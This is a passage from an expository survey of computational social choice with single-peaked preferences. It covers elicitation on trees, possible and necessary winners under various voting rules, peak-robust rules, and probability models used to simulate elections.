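Candidates who don't fit on a single line sometimes fit on a tree, a network of branches with no loops. For example, left-wing, right-wing and regionalist parties might each branch off from a centrist party. Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if they are single-peaked along every path through it. A line is the simplest tree, with one path and two ends.

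Dey and Misra (2018), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, extended Conitzer's results to this case. Their method has three steps:

1. Cut the tree into separate paths that together include every candidate.
2. Find the voter's ranking of the candidates on each path, using Conitzer's method for a known axis.
3. Merge the rankings two at a time until there is only one.

The second step takes a number of questions proportional to m. Each round of merging takes at most m more questions and halves the number of rankings left to merge. A tree with ℓ ends can be cut into at most ℓ paths, so the total for each voter grows in proportion to m log(ℓ).

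Some trees do require that many questions. If ℓ arms of equal length t meet at a central candidate, a voter may rank the centre first, then the candidates one step away in any order, then those two steps away in any order, and so on. This gives at least (ℓ!)^t possible rankings, and in the worst case each answer rules out at most half of those remaining. With four arms of length two, there are nine candidates and at least 576 rankings, so the pollster needs at least ten questions, compared with eight for nine candidates on a line.

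The extreme case is a star, in which every other candidate is linked directly to the centre. Single-peakedness on a star requires only that the centre come first or second. With eight candidates, 10,080 of the 40,320 rankings qualify, and the pollster needs at least 14 questions, compared with 16 for unrestricted preferences. As the number of candidates grows, the number of questions needed for a star grows at the same rate as for unrestricted rankings.

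A tree can therefore be compact and still give the pollster little help. In a star, for example, no two candidates are more than two steps apart. Dey and Misra show that limiting each candidate to three branches doesn't guarantee a saving either, because such a tree can still have many ends. A tree that is close to a line does help. If removing d candidates would leave a line, the number of questions per voter grows in proportion to m + d log(d).

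The branches also make it harder to find a winner. On a line, about log₂(m) questions per voter are enough to find a candidate whom no other beats by majority. Dey and Misra prove that on a star the number of questions per voter has to grow in proportion to m. They also prove that on a line the pollster can't improve on the logarithmic rate if he finishes questioning each voter before starting on the next.

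### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies the same idea to ballots and voting rules that Conitzer didn't cover. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025), Springham, Elkind and colleagues study approval voting, in which a voter marks every candidate she finds acceptable. They assume these candidates form an unbroken run on the axis. Their examples include city budget votes with more than 150 projects and an Austrian online debate on climate law with over 1,000 comments to vote on, too many for anyone to judge one by one.

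The pollster can ask whether a voter approves of a particular candidate, or whether everyone she approves of lies between two given points. Once he finds one candidate she approves of, two binary searches will find the ends of her range of approved candidates. Finding that first candidate is harder, because a voter who approves of only one or two could reject many suggestions. Springham and colleagues therefore assume that voters fall into groups and that each voter's end points come from a known probability distribution for her group. The pollster then asks about candidates on a finer and finer grid until she approves of one. On average, the number of questions per voter grows only with log(m).

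Electing a committee that represents large groups of voters fairly can take even fewer questions. Springham and colleagues give a method whose average number of questions per voter depends on the size of the committee and the number of voter groups, but not on the number of candidates. The method always guarantees fair representation, though the number of questions it asks depends on chance.

In instant-runoff voting, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out and those votes pass to each voter's next choice, until someone wins. In *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) measure how much information voters have to send, counting one bit for each yes-or-no answer. They prove that with n voters, m candidates and unrestricted preferences, the total must grow in proportion to n(log m)², which settles a question open since 2005. If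 preferences are single-peaked on a known axis, the total grows only in proportion to n log(m).

The saving comes from the transfers. When a voter's candidate drops out, her next choice must be the nearest remaining candidate on the left or right, so one comparison is enough to identify it. Few voters have to answer in each round, because the candidate who drops out never has more than an average share of the votes. With eight candidates, each voter first answers three questions to reveal her peak. According to the formula from de Panafieu and colleagues, the later rounds require at most about 1.2 more answers per voter on average, for a total of at most about 4.2, compared with seven for a full ranking.

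In return, voters have to be available for longer. With Conitzer's methods, the pollster finishes with each voter before moving to the next, so voters can leave once they have answered. In the instant-runoff procedure, voters may have to come back whenever their candidate is eliminated. De Panafieu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large political elections but reasonable for small groups voting online.

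## Who can still win when some first choices are unknown?

A pollster who only wants to know who will win can often stop before learning every voter's first choice. To know when to stop, he has to work out which candidates could still win. Konczak and Lang (2005), in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, introduced the terms "possible winner" for a candidate who wins in at least one completion of the votes and "necessary winner" for one who wins in all of them. Once only one possible winner is left, she is also the necessary winner, and further questions can't change the result.

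If the pollster knows that preferences are single-peaked on a certain axis, he can ignore every completion that doesn't fit that axis. This can shorten the list of possible winners but never lengthen it. The voting rule affects how much the list shrinks and how hard it is to work out.

### The candidates between two medians

The easiest case is a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, who by Black's theorem is the median peak. For an odd number of voters, Walsh gave this method in 2007:

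1. Find each voter's leftmost and rightmost possible peaks.
2. Take the median of all the leftmost peaks. Call it L.
3. Take the median of all the rightmost peaks. Call it R.
4. The possible Condorcet winners are the candidates from L to R, including both. If L and R are the same candidate, she is the necessary Condorcet winner.

Nobody outside this range can win. In any completion, every voter's peak is at or to the right of their leftmost possible peak. Moving a peak to the right never moves the median to the left, so the median is at L or further right. The same argument with the rightmost possible peaks shows that the median is at R or further left.

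Walsh states without further argument that every candidate from L to R can win, but the proof is short. For any candidate c in this range, suppose each voter's peak is whichever of her possible peaks is nearest to c on the axis. Since L is at or to the left of c, a majority of voters have their leftmost possible peak at c or to its left, so their chosen peaks are also at c or to its left. Similarly, since R is at or to the right of c, a majority have their chosen peaks at c or to its right. The median peak must then be c.

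Here are five voters on the axis A, B, C, D, E:

| Voter | Declared comparisons | Possible peaks | Leftmost | Rightmost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B over A, B over C | B | B | B |
| 3 | B over A, C over D | B, C | B | C |
| 4 | C over B | C, D, E | C | E |
| 5 | E over D | E | E | E |

The leftmost peaks are A, B, B, C and E, with median B. The rightmost peaks, in axis order, are A, B, C, E and E, with median C. Only B and C can still be the Condorcet winner.

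The pollster knows least about voter 4, but he doesn't need to ask her anything, because her peak is at C or further right and the median is the same wherever in that range it is. He only needs to ask voter 3 whether she prefers B to C. If she does, B wins; otherwise, C wins.

Without the axis, any of the five candidates could still win given the same declarations, because each could be the first choice of three voters. D, for example, could be the first choice of voters 1, 2 and 4.

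The method also works for weighted votes if each peak is counted as many times as the weight of the vote. It requires each voter's possible peaks to form an unbroken run, as they do when the evidence consists of declared comparisons. Suppose instead that the pollster knows only that three voters all rank C second. Each voter's peak is then B or D, so L is B and R is D. C lies between them but can't win, because the median peak has to be some voter's first choice.

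### The same voters under plurality

Under plurality, each voter votes for her favourite and the candidate with the most votes wins. If the five voters in the table use this rule, A, B and E have one certain vote each. Voter 3 will add a vote for B or C, and voter 4 will add one for C, D or E.

B, C and E could each win outright with two votes. A and D can't get more than one, but they could tie for first place. If voter 3 chooses C and voter 4 chooses D, all five candidates have one vote. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) distinguishes these cases by calling a candidate who can at least share first place a possible co-winner. The possible outright winners are no longer consecutive, since D is missing between C and E. The pollster also can't skip voter 4, whose vote could tie E with B or put E ahead of everyone.

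Walsh gives four reasons to use other rules, even though the Condorcet winner is much easier to predict. First, the Condorcet winner does not reflect how strongly voters feel. Second, the organisers may not know anyone's first choice. For instance, a website may ask shoppers only for an acceptable range of prices, and approval voting may suit such answers better. Third, the organisers may want a rule with other merits, such as the Borda count, which gives weight to lower choices. Fourth, the Condorcet winner may be infeasible, so a rule that ranks all the candidates can help.

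The last reason is weaker than the others. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting already ranks all the candidates, so the group could move on to the next candidate in that ranking. However, the pollster would need to know more than the original peaks to work out who that is.

### An instant-runoff election that depends on a sum

Under instant-runoff voting, which Walsh calls STV, the result depends on who is eliminated first, and knowing the axis may not make the possible winners easier to find.

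Suppose three candidates are arranged in the order A, B, C, and votes have different weights, as they do at a shareholders' meeting. The pollster knows three of the votes. One has weight 11 and the ranking B, C, A. The other two have weight 8 each, one with the ranking A, B, C and the other with the ranking C, B, A. Three more voters, with weights 2, 2 and 4, have not declared any preferences. The table shows some of the ways they could vote.

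| First choices of the unknown voters | A | B | C | Drops out first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for A, 2 and 2 for C | 12 | 11 | 12 | B | C |
| 4 and 2 for A, 2 for C | 14 | 11 | 10 | C | B |
| 2 for A, 4 and 2 for C | 10 | 11 | 14 | A | B |
| 4 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C | 12 | 13 | 10 | C | B |

C wins only if the unknown weight divides evenly between A and C. B then drops out, and B's 11 votes pass to C. In every other case, A or C drops out first. Because preferences are single-peaked and B is in the middle, all of that candidate's votes go to B, who wins. The three unknown voters can choose their favourites in 27 ways, of which two elect C and 25 elect B.

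Walsh's proof builds an election like this from any list of whole numbers with an even total, 2k. Each number becomes an unknown voter with twice that weight, and the known votes give B 6k − 1 and A and C 4k each. In the example the numbers are 1, 1 and 2, so k is 2. An even split of the unknown votes gives A and C 6k each, one more than B, so B finishes last. Doubling makes all the unknown weights even, so any other split leaves either A or C with at most 6k − 2, behind B.

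C is therefore a possible winner exactly when the list can be divided into two groups with the same sum. Deciding whether a list can be divided in this way is known as the partition problem, and it is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed division quickly, but nobody has a method that is sure to find one in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A polynomial method for one NP-complete problem would give a polynomial method for all of them. (From here on, "easy" means that a polynomial method exists, and "hard" means that the problem is NP-complete or at least as difficult.)

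At one point, the 2007 proof incorrectly gives B as the winner under an even split. The winner should be C, as in the version of the proof in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (Walsh, 2008).

The same construction shows that it is hard to tell whether B is the necessary winner, since B is certain to win only if no even division exists. Walsh also uses it to show that a group of voters may find it hard to tell whether strategic voting can elect a given candidate. With three candidates, all these results also hold for a runoff between the top two.

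If the rule elects the Condorcet winner, the pollster could predict the result of this election without asking anyone. The total weight is 35, and neither A nor C can be the first choice of voters with a combined weight above 16, so the median peak is B in all 27 cases.

These results are about worst cases with weighted votes. Walsh points out that finding the possible winners is easy if every vote counts the same and the number of candidates is fixed, because only a limited number of different ballots exist. Even with weights, a computer can solve the partition problem quickly unless the numbers are enormous. Weights are still useful when every vote is equal, because they can represent people who are sure to vote alike. For example, Walsh replaces a voter of weight 4 with four voters whose votes are perfectly correlated. Calculating whether a candidate's chance of winning is above a given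 level can therefore be hard even when nobody's vote has extra weight.

### Why it is easier to tell that a result is settled

Researchers first studied these problems without assuming single-peaked preferences. Konczak and Lang reported that possible and necessary winners are easy to find under scoring rules, which give each candidate points according to her place in every ranking. They were right about necessary winners, but later work narrowed the easy cases for possible winners to plurality and veto, the rule under which a voter gives one point to everyone except her last choice. As Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, finding possible winners is NP-complete for every other scoring rule that meets a mild regularity condition.

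The difference comes from how many rivals the pollster must consider at once. To check that candidate c is certain to win, he can take one rival at a time. For each voter, he picks the completion that helps this rival most against c, then adds up the points. If no rival can overtake c, then c is the necessary winner. To show that c could win, he must find a single set of completions in which c ties or beats every rival at once, and completing a ballot to hold back one rival may help another.

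In his 2008 paper, Walsh asks when a pollster can stop collecting preferences, given that they are single-peaked on a known axis. He reports that this is easy to decide for plurality, Borda and veto, even with weighted votes, but hard for instant-runoff voting. Single-peakedness makes the biggest difference to the cup, a knockout of pairwise majority votes. It is hard to tell from declared comparisons whether a cup is settled when there are four or more candidates, votes are weighted and preferences are unrestricted. Single-peaked preferences make this easy, because the Condorcet winner exists and wins every round, whatever the draw.

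For the cup, Walsh relies on a test that counts how many voters have declared a preference for one candidate over each of the others. The pollster must first add the comparisons that the axis implies. If the axis runs A, B, C and two of three voters say they prefer A to B, then A is the first choice of both and is certain to win. A count of the declared comparisons alone would not show this, because neither voter has compared A with C.

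### When the pollster knows roughly where each voter stands

Imber and colleagues instead assume that the pollster knows each candidate's exact position on one or more issues, but knows only a range for each voter's position on each issue, such as "somewhere between the centre and the moderate right". Each voter ranks the candidates by their distance from the voter's own position.

Suppose there is one issue, three candidates are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on it, and a voter is somewhere from 1 to 3. She could have four of the six possible rankings. A pollster who didn't know the axis couldn't single out those four with a list of declared comparisons. Each pair of candidates appears in both orders among the four, so the list would have to be empty, and an empty list allows all six. These four are exactly the single-peaked rankings, but with more candidates, the positions would also rule out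 many single-peaked rankings.

On a single issue, Walsh's two medians still give the possible Condorcet winners. A voter's possible peaks are the candidates nearest to some point in her interval, and they form an unbroken run. Imber and colleagues study scoring rules and approval voting. They prove that necessary winners are easy to find under every scoring rule, for any fixed number of issues. To check whether c is a necessary winner, the pollster can list all of each voter's possible rankings, because there are far fewer than with unrestricted preferences, and then compare c with one rival at a time.

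Finding the possible winners takes more ingenuity. Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of her k nearest candidates. On a line, these candidates are always consecutive, though the pollster may not know which ones they are. Imber and colleagues treat this as a problem of scheduling jobs on machines. The candidates, from left to right, are the time slots, and each voter is a job that must take k consecutive slots within her range.

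To test whether c can win, first give her a point from every voter who could approve of her. This never hurts her chances, because changing one ballot this way adds one point to her score and at most one to anyone else's. Then take as many machines as c has points. Each machine can run one job at a time, so c can win exactly when all the jobs fit on the machines.

For example, suppose k is 2, the candidates are A to E, and one voter is sure to approve of A and B. Two other voters will each approve of two neighbours somewhere from B to E. A will have one point, so she can win only if nobody else has more than one. B already has one point, so the other two voters would each need two candidates from C, D and E without overlapping, which is impossible. If there were a sixth candidate, F, and both voters' ranges included her, one voter could approve of C and D and the other of E and F. A would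 then share first place.

With one issue, possible winners under k-approval are easy to find for any k, because polynomial methods exist for scheduling jobs of equal length. Under approval voting, they are hard to find even with one issue. Imber and colleagues assume that each voter approves of every candidate within a certain distance. The pollster knows this distance, but it varies from voter to voter, so the jobs have different lengths, and scheduling them is NP-complete even on one machine. With two or more issues, k-approval becomes hard too, for any k of at least 3.

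Rules under which every voter gives the top score to more than half of the candidates are easy for a simpler reason. The candidates in the middle of the line get the top score from everybody, so a candidate nearer the ends can win only if every voter could give her the top score too. The pollster can check this one voter at a time.

In *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information*, Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese (2025) extend the scheduling method to rules that give points only to the top k places, where k is fixed. The Eurovision Song Contest uses such a rule (12, 10, 8, 7 and so on down to 1), as does the NBA's most valuable player vote (10, 7, 5, 3 and 1). In their version, a job can take up several machines in one slot and fewer in the next, to match the points the voter gives to each candidate.

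On a line, the possible winners under these rules can be found in polynomial time for any fixed k, but the method may still be too slow to use. Shachnai and colleagues prove a bound on the running time that grows with the number of voters raised to the power 1 + k + 3k². The exponent is 15 if k is 2, 81 for the NBA vote and 311 for Eurovision. The actual running time might be much lower, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. They also give a method for any scoring rule and any number of issues that runs in polynomial time if the number of candidates is fixed.

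When votes are weighted, it is hard to tell whether a candidate can still win, even under plurality. The proof uses three candidates at positions 1, 2 and 4. Each unknown voter is somewhere from 1 to 2 and so will vote for one of the first two candidates. The third candidate has a known supporter whose weight is half the total weight of the unknown voters. She can tie for first place only if the unknown weight splits evenly between her rivals, and deciding whether it can is the partition problem again. It is still easy to tell whether a candidate is certain to win this election, as it is under every scoring rule.

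The table summarises the results for voters whose positions are known only as intervals.

| Rule | Could this candidate win? | Is she certain to win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality or veto | Easy for any number of issues | Easy |
| k-approval | Easy for one issue, hard for two or more if k is at least 3 | Easy |
| Points for the top k places only, k fixed | Easy for one issue | Easy |
| Borda | Unknown for one issue | Easy |
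| Approval of everyone within a known distance | Hard even for one issue | Easy for one or two issues |
| Plurality with weighted votes | Hard even for one issue | Easy |
| k-approval with weighted votes, k at least half the candidates | Easy for one issue | Easy |
| Borda with weighted votes | Hard for one issue and four candidates | Easy |

The most notable gap is for Borda. Shachnai and colleagues point out that proving the problem hard for Borda would also settle how hard it is to manipulate a Borda election when preferences are single-peaked, a question that has been open for more than a decade.

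### Electing a committee without complete ballots

When a group elects a committee, the organisers may care more about making it fair than about predicting who wins. *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) shows how to guarantee fairness when most of each ballot is missing. Each voter has a range of acceptable positions on every issue and approves of the candidates whose positions all fall within her ranges. The organisers know the candidates' positions but not the voters' ranges.

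The standard of fairness is called EJR+. With n voters and k seats, if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve of the same unelected candidate, at least one of them must approve of ℓ or more committee members. For example, with 100 voters and five seats, if 20 voters all approve of the same unelected candidate, at least one of them must approve of a committee member.

The method starts with a guess at a fair committee. The organisers then ask each voter about the committee members and a few other candidates who are well spread out along each issue. The answers show exactly which committee members a voter approves of and limit which other candidates she could approve of. For each unelected candidate, the organisers count all the voters who might belong to a group with a complaint. If every count is below the limit, the committee is fair no matter how voters would have filled in the rest of their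 ballots. Otherwise, the organisers ask every voter for a full ballot and use a standard rule that always produces a fair committee.

Like checking for a necessary winner, this means assuming the worst about whatever is unknown. The number of questions saved depends on a good first guess, but the guarantee holds regardless. If the electorate is large enough, the average number of questions per voter grows in proportion to d log(dk), where d is the number of issues, and doesn't depend on the number of candidates. The earlier method for a single issue, from 2025, required the distribution of voters' ranges to be known and in general guaranteed only weaker forms of fairness. The new method can estimate that distribution from the voters' answers. If the organisers also want to limit the number of questions for every voter, they may need an electorate that grows slightly faster than the number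 of candidates.

Predicting which committees could win is harder. Imber and colleagues show that their result for approval voting carries over, so it is hard to tell whether a given committee could win, even with one issue. It is easy to tell whether a committee is certain to win under a large class of rules when there are at most two issues.

### When only the first choices are known

Sometimes voters' first choices are known but the rest of their rankings are not, as with an ordinary ballot paper. If preferences are single-peaked, first choices are enough to identify the Condorcet winner but not to settle every other majority vote. For example, if five voters have their peaks at A, A, C, D and E, either B or E could beat the other, depending on how the voters at C and D rank them.

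In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) ask which rules are safe to use with this kind of evidence. They consider rules that may choose one or more alternatives, and call a rule peak-robust if no single-peaked preferences with the given peaks would let an excluded alternative beat a chosen one. In the example, a rule that chose B and C but not E would fail because E might beat B.

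They add two more conditions. A rule is efficient if it never chooses an alternative when everybody prefers another. It is tail-invariant if the result stays the same when the leftmost and rightmost peaks change but all the peaks in between stay where they are. Tail-invariance comes from statistics, where a good estimate shouldn't depend much on a few extreme observations. Their main theorem is that, for an odd number of voters, the median rule is the only one that meets all three conditions.

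Most of the argument follows from the fact that single-peakedness does not determine how voters rank alternatives on opposite sides of their peaks. Suppose the median is not at either end of the axis, and a peak-robust rule chooses some alternative to the right of it. A majority of voters have their peaks at the median or to its left, and all of them might prefer any alternative on the left to the chosen one. The rule must therefore also choose everything on the left. By the same reasoning, it must then choose everything on the right, and it must include the median because the median beats every other alternative. So the rule chooses either the median alone or every alternative.

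Efficiency and tail invariance are supposed to rule out choosing every alternative. If nobody's peak is at the left-hand end, for instance, there is another alternative that everybody prefers to that one, so an efficient rule can't choose it. The proof moves an extreme peak inwards to create such a case. But this doesn't work if each end is the peak of two voters, because moving one voter's peak leaves the other's in place.

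The theorem as stated holds for three voters but not for five. A counterexample with five voters and the alternatives A, B and C is the rule that chooses all three alternatives whenever at least two peaks are at A and at least two are at C, and otherwise chooses the median. This rule meets all three of the theorem's conditions.

Nakada and Yoshimura also discuss a stronger condition that avoids the problem. It requires that no chosen alternative could lose to any other alternative, chosen or not. With an odd number of voters, only the median peak meets this condition.

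They also consider a weaker condition, under which a rule has to add an alternative only if it is certain to beat one already chosen. The rules that meet this condition are those that choose an unbroken stretch of the axis that includes the median. With five voters, one such rule chooses everything from the second peak to the fourth.

Sixty years earlier, Farquharson had also reasoned from first choices in his letter on British politics. He imagined a constituency in which Labour had 49 per cent of the vote, the Conservatives 43 and the Liberals 8, and he assumed that the Liberals' second choices divided evenly. With supporters of both other parties putting the Liberals second, this gives three majority votes:

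- The Liberal beats the Conservative by 57 per cent to 43.
- The Liberal beats Labour by 51 per cent to 49.
- Labour beats the Conservative by 53 per cent to 47.

The first two results need only single-peakedness. Neither of the outer parties has a majority of first choices, so the median peak is Liberal, and the Liberal is certain to be the Condorcet winner with only 8 per cent of the vote. The third result also depends, but not very much, on Farquharson's guess about Liberal supporters. Labour stays ahead unless more than seven-eighths of them prefer the Conservatives. Under plurality, which Britain uses, Labour would win the seat. Under instant-runoff voting, the Liberal would drop out first, and the seat would go to whichever of the other two parties most voters preferred.

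## How probable is each candidate as the unknown first choice?

In the five-voter example above, the winner was B or C, depending on which was voter 3's first choice. The pollster knew that both were possible, but not which was more likely, because single-peakedness rules out some candidates without assigning probabilities to the rest. To get those probabilities, he has to add a model of how common each kind of voter is.

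There is more than one way to treat the possibilities as equally likely, so we still have to choose one. Of the 16 single-peaked rankings of five candidates, six have their peak at C and one at A, so C is six times as likely as A to be the first choice if all rankings are equally likely. If all peaks are equally likely instead, the ranking A, B, C, D, E is six times as likely as the average ranking with C on top.

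### Three models of the same voter

The equal-rankings model gives each of the 16 rankings a probability of 1/16. *Generating Single Peaked Votes* (Walsh, 2015) shows how to draw a ranking with these probabilities by filling it in from the bottom. A coin toss for each place decides whether the leftmost or rightmost remaining candidate goes there. The last remaining candidate is the peak, so the number of candidates to its left equals the number of times the coin chose the leftmost. With four tosses, the probabilities of zero to four such choices are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, which are the probabilities that the peak is A, B, C, D and E respectively.

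The equal-peaks model instead builds each ranking from the top. Each candidate has a probability of 1/5 of being the peak, and each following place goes to the nearest unranked candidate on the left or right, depending on a coin toss. Conitzer drew his artificial voters this way in his first simulation. Some rankings are much more likely than others because no more tosses are needed once the ranking reaches one end of the axis. A, B, C, D, E needs no tosses after A is chosen as the peak, so it has a probability of 1/5, while B, C, D, E, A needs three tosses to go the same way and has a probability of 1/40.

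In the position model, the voter is at a random point on a scale from 0 to 100, with every point equally likely, and ranks the candidates by distance. Suppose candidates A to E are at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90. The midpoints between neighbours are 15, 35, 65 and 85, so A is the favourite of everyone from 0 to 15, B of everyone from 15 to 35, and so on.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
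| Equal rankings | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Equal peaks | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Position | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

The last row depends on where the candidates stand. If they were at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, each would be the favourite of 20 per cent of voters. In his second simulation, Conitzer drew the candidates' positions at random too. With five candidates, each of the two end candidates is then the favourite 25 per cent of the time on average, and each of the other three about 17 per cent. The end candidates do better because they have no rival on one side.

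### Updating on one comparison

The pollster now asks the voter whether she prefers B or D, and she chooses B. He uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities. For each candidate, he multiplies the original probability that the candidate is her peak by the chance that a voter with that peak would prefer B to D. He then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

A voter whose peak is A or B is certain to prefer B to D, and one whose peak is D or E is certain not to. If her peak is C, the chance is one half in all three models, though for different reasons:

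- With equal rankings, three of the six rankings with C on top put B above D.
- With equal peaks, a coin decides whether B or D comes second.
- In the position model, C's supporters stand between 35 and 65, and those to the left of 50 prefer B.

The products and the revised probabilities are as follows:

| Model | A | B | C | Total | Revised A | Revised B | Revised C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
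| Equal rankings | 1/16 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Equal peaks | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Position | 15/100 | 20/100 | 15/100 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |

All three models give D and E zero probability because the axis rules them out, but the probabilities of A, B and C differ between models. A is the least likely of these three if rankings are equally likely, but ties with B as the most likely if peaks are equally likely.

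Suppose the voter then says that she prefers C to A. This excludes A and leaves B and C. If her peak is B, she prefers C to A with probability 3/4 with equal rankings, 1/2 with equal peaks and 1/4 in the position model. The probability is lowest in the position model because most of B's supporters there are closer to A at 10 than to C at 50. B and C are now equally likely to be her first choice with equal rankings or equal peaks, while in the position model the probability of C is 3/4.

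The same method gives each possible winner a probability of winning. Voter 3 in the earlier example preferred B to A and C to D. The probability that her peak is B, and so that B wins, is 40 per cent with equal rankings or in the position model, and 50 per cent with equal peaks.

These calculations assume that the pollster chose the question. If the voter volunteered that she prefers B to D, she may have mentioned B because it is her favourite, so the probability that B is her first choice should be higher.

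### More candidates make the models differ more

With five candidates, the probability that C is the favourite is 37.5 per cent if all single-peaked rankings are equally likely, and 20 per cent if all peaks are equally likely. The gap widens with more candidates. With 101 candidates and equally likely rankings, the peak's position follows the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, which is rarely far from 50. About 96 per cent of voters therefore have their peaks among the middle 21 candidates, compared with 21 per cent if peaks are equally likely. The difference is even greater at the ends of the axis. Walsh points out that the probability of the ranking that runs straight from left to right shrinks exponentially with the number of candidates, n, if rankings are equally likely, but is one in n if peaks are. With 20 candidates, that probability is one in 524,288 under equally likely rankings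 and one in 20 under equally likely peaks.

The two models therefore produce different artificial elections. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) finds more polarization with equal peaks and more agreement with equal rankings. Boehmer and colleagues measure each model's distance from unanimity by comparing how often each candidate takes each place. The distance is 0 for a unanimous election and 1 for an election in which every candidate takes every place equally often. For equal rankings, it falls from 0.44 with ten candidates to 0.09 with 300, so voters come close to agreeing on one ranking as candidates are added. For equal peaks, it hardly changes.

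The equal-peaks model is more like the position model. Szufa and colleagues find that, by the same measure, its elections are almost indistinguishable from those in which voters and candidates take random positions on a line. A researcher who thinks opinion is spread evenly along a spectrum could use either model. The equal-rankings model suits an electorate in which most people favour someone near the centre and few favour the extremes.

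### What researchers use the models for

Researchers mostly use these models to generate artificial elections for testing how fast an algorithm runs or how often a voting rule goes wrong. Szufa and colleagues cite a survey of more than 160 conference papers from 2009 to 2023 with election experiments. Nearly two-thirds used only artificial data, and about half of those that studied ranked ballots used a single source. Some studies use more than one model. For example, *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) draws preferences from both the equal-rankings and equal-peaks models.

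Using a single model is risky, because the choice of model can decide the result. Suppose an instant-runoff election has three candidates, ordered A, B, C, and a computer draws a large number of voters independently. If all single-peaked rankings are equally likely, B gets about half the first choices and A and C about a quarter each, so B almost always wins. If all peaks are equally likely, each candidate gets about a third, and B comes last and is eliminated in about one election out of three. B is still the Condorcet winner in those elections, since neither A nor C has a majority of first choices. That failure rate is hardly a realistic forecast, because equal peaks make every large election a near-tie between all three candidates.

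Drawing new candidate positions for each election avoids this problem. McCune and Wilson (2026) do this in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* to estimate how often instant-runoff voting elects a candidate who is the weakest by some reasonable standard. One standard is the lowest Borda score. With three candidates, a candidate's Borda score is two points for each first place and one for each second place.

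Here is how such a candidate can win when the axis is A, B, C and there are 100 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 |
| B, A, C | 16 |
| B, C, A | 11 |
| C, B, A | 38 |

B has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A then beats C by 51 votes to 49. Yet A has the lowest Borda score, with 86 points to C's 87 and B's 127. B would have beaten A by 65 to 35 and C by 62 to 38. When weak candidates win in McCune and Wilson's simulations, they tend to win in this way, after a centrist Condorcet winner is eliminated in the first round.

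For each model, they simulated 100,000 elections with three candidates and 4,001 voters, who ranked the candidates by distance. In the simplest model, voters and candidates come from one bell curve. In another, both come from two equal camps, which are bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A third model puts 60 per cent of the voters in the left-hand camp. The table shows how often the winner was the weakest candidate by three standards when every voter ranked all the candidates.

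| Model | Lowest Borda score | Greatest total distance from voters | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 1.74% | 0.19% | 0% |
| Two equal camps | 8.86% | 0.69% | 0% |
| Camps of 60% and 40% | 1.68% | 3.68% | 0% |
| No axis, all six rankings equally likely | 2.81% | – | 7.18% |

With 100,000 elections per model, random error in the simulated figures is no more than about a tenth of a percentage point, so the differences between models come from their assumptions. The candidate with the lowest Borda score wins five times as often when voters form two equal camps as when they follow one bell curve, even though preferences are single-peaked in both models.

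The zeros follow from single-peakedness alone and don't depend on the probability model. No voter ranks the middle candidate last, so a majority must rank one of the outer two last. That candidate loses to each of the others in a two-way vote, and so can't win an instant-runoff election, because the winner must beat the last remaining rival by a majority.

Incomplete ballots change the estimates considerably. McCune and Wilson repeated the simulations, giving each voter a 35 per cent chance of naming only one candidate, roughly the typical rate in American three-candidate elections. With two equal camps, the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters won 9.8 per cent of the time instead of 0.69 per cent. The candidate with the lowest Borda score won 2.3 per cent of the time instead of 8.86 per cent when unranked candidates shared the remaining points.

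They also checked real ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States. Most of these elections had more than three candidates, so they ran the instant-runoff count until three were left, then filled in the incomplete ballots in proportion to the complete ones. The candidate with the lowest Borda score won one of 325 Australian elections, 17 of 1,128 Scottish ones and one of 401 American ones. These rates, from 0.25 to 1.5 per cent, are lower than for any model in the table. But the candidate with the most last places won 19 of the Australian elections, 101 of the Scottish ones and 11 of the American ones, which could not have happened if all the completed ballots had been single-peaked. Most of the Scottish elections had several seats to fill, so their ballots are a poor guide to contests with one winner.

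### Which model is closest to real elections?

Treating all single-peaked rankings as equally likely fits the available data better than treating all peaks as equally likely, but the data provide little evidence about political voters on a left–right axis. Boehmer and colleagues compared both models with 165 elections, each with ten candidates and 100 voters, that earlier researchers had generated from 11 sets of real data. Four of the sets were political, four came from sport and three from surveys. Because real rankings seldom fit an axis exactly, Boehmer and colleagues added random noise to the single-peaked rankings and chose the amount that fitted each election best.

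They also tried the Mallows model, which has no axis. It assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. This model was the closest for 145 of the 165 elections. Equal rankings with noise were on average only 0.03 further from the data than the best model, on the scale described above. Equal peaks did considerably worse and beat equal rankings in only three elections. For one election from Aspen, Colorado, the distances were 0.16 with equal rankings, 0.18 with the Mallows model and 0.27 with equal peaks. For one from North Dublin, they were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16 in the same order.

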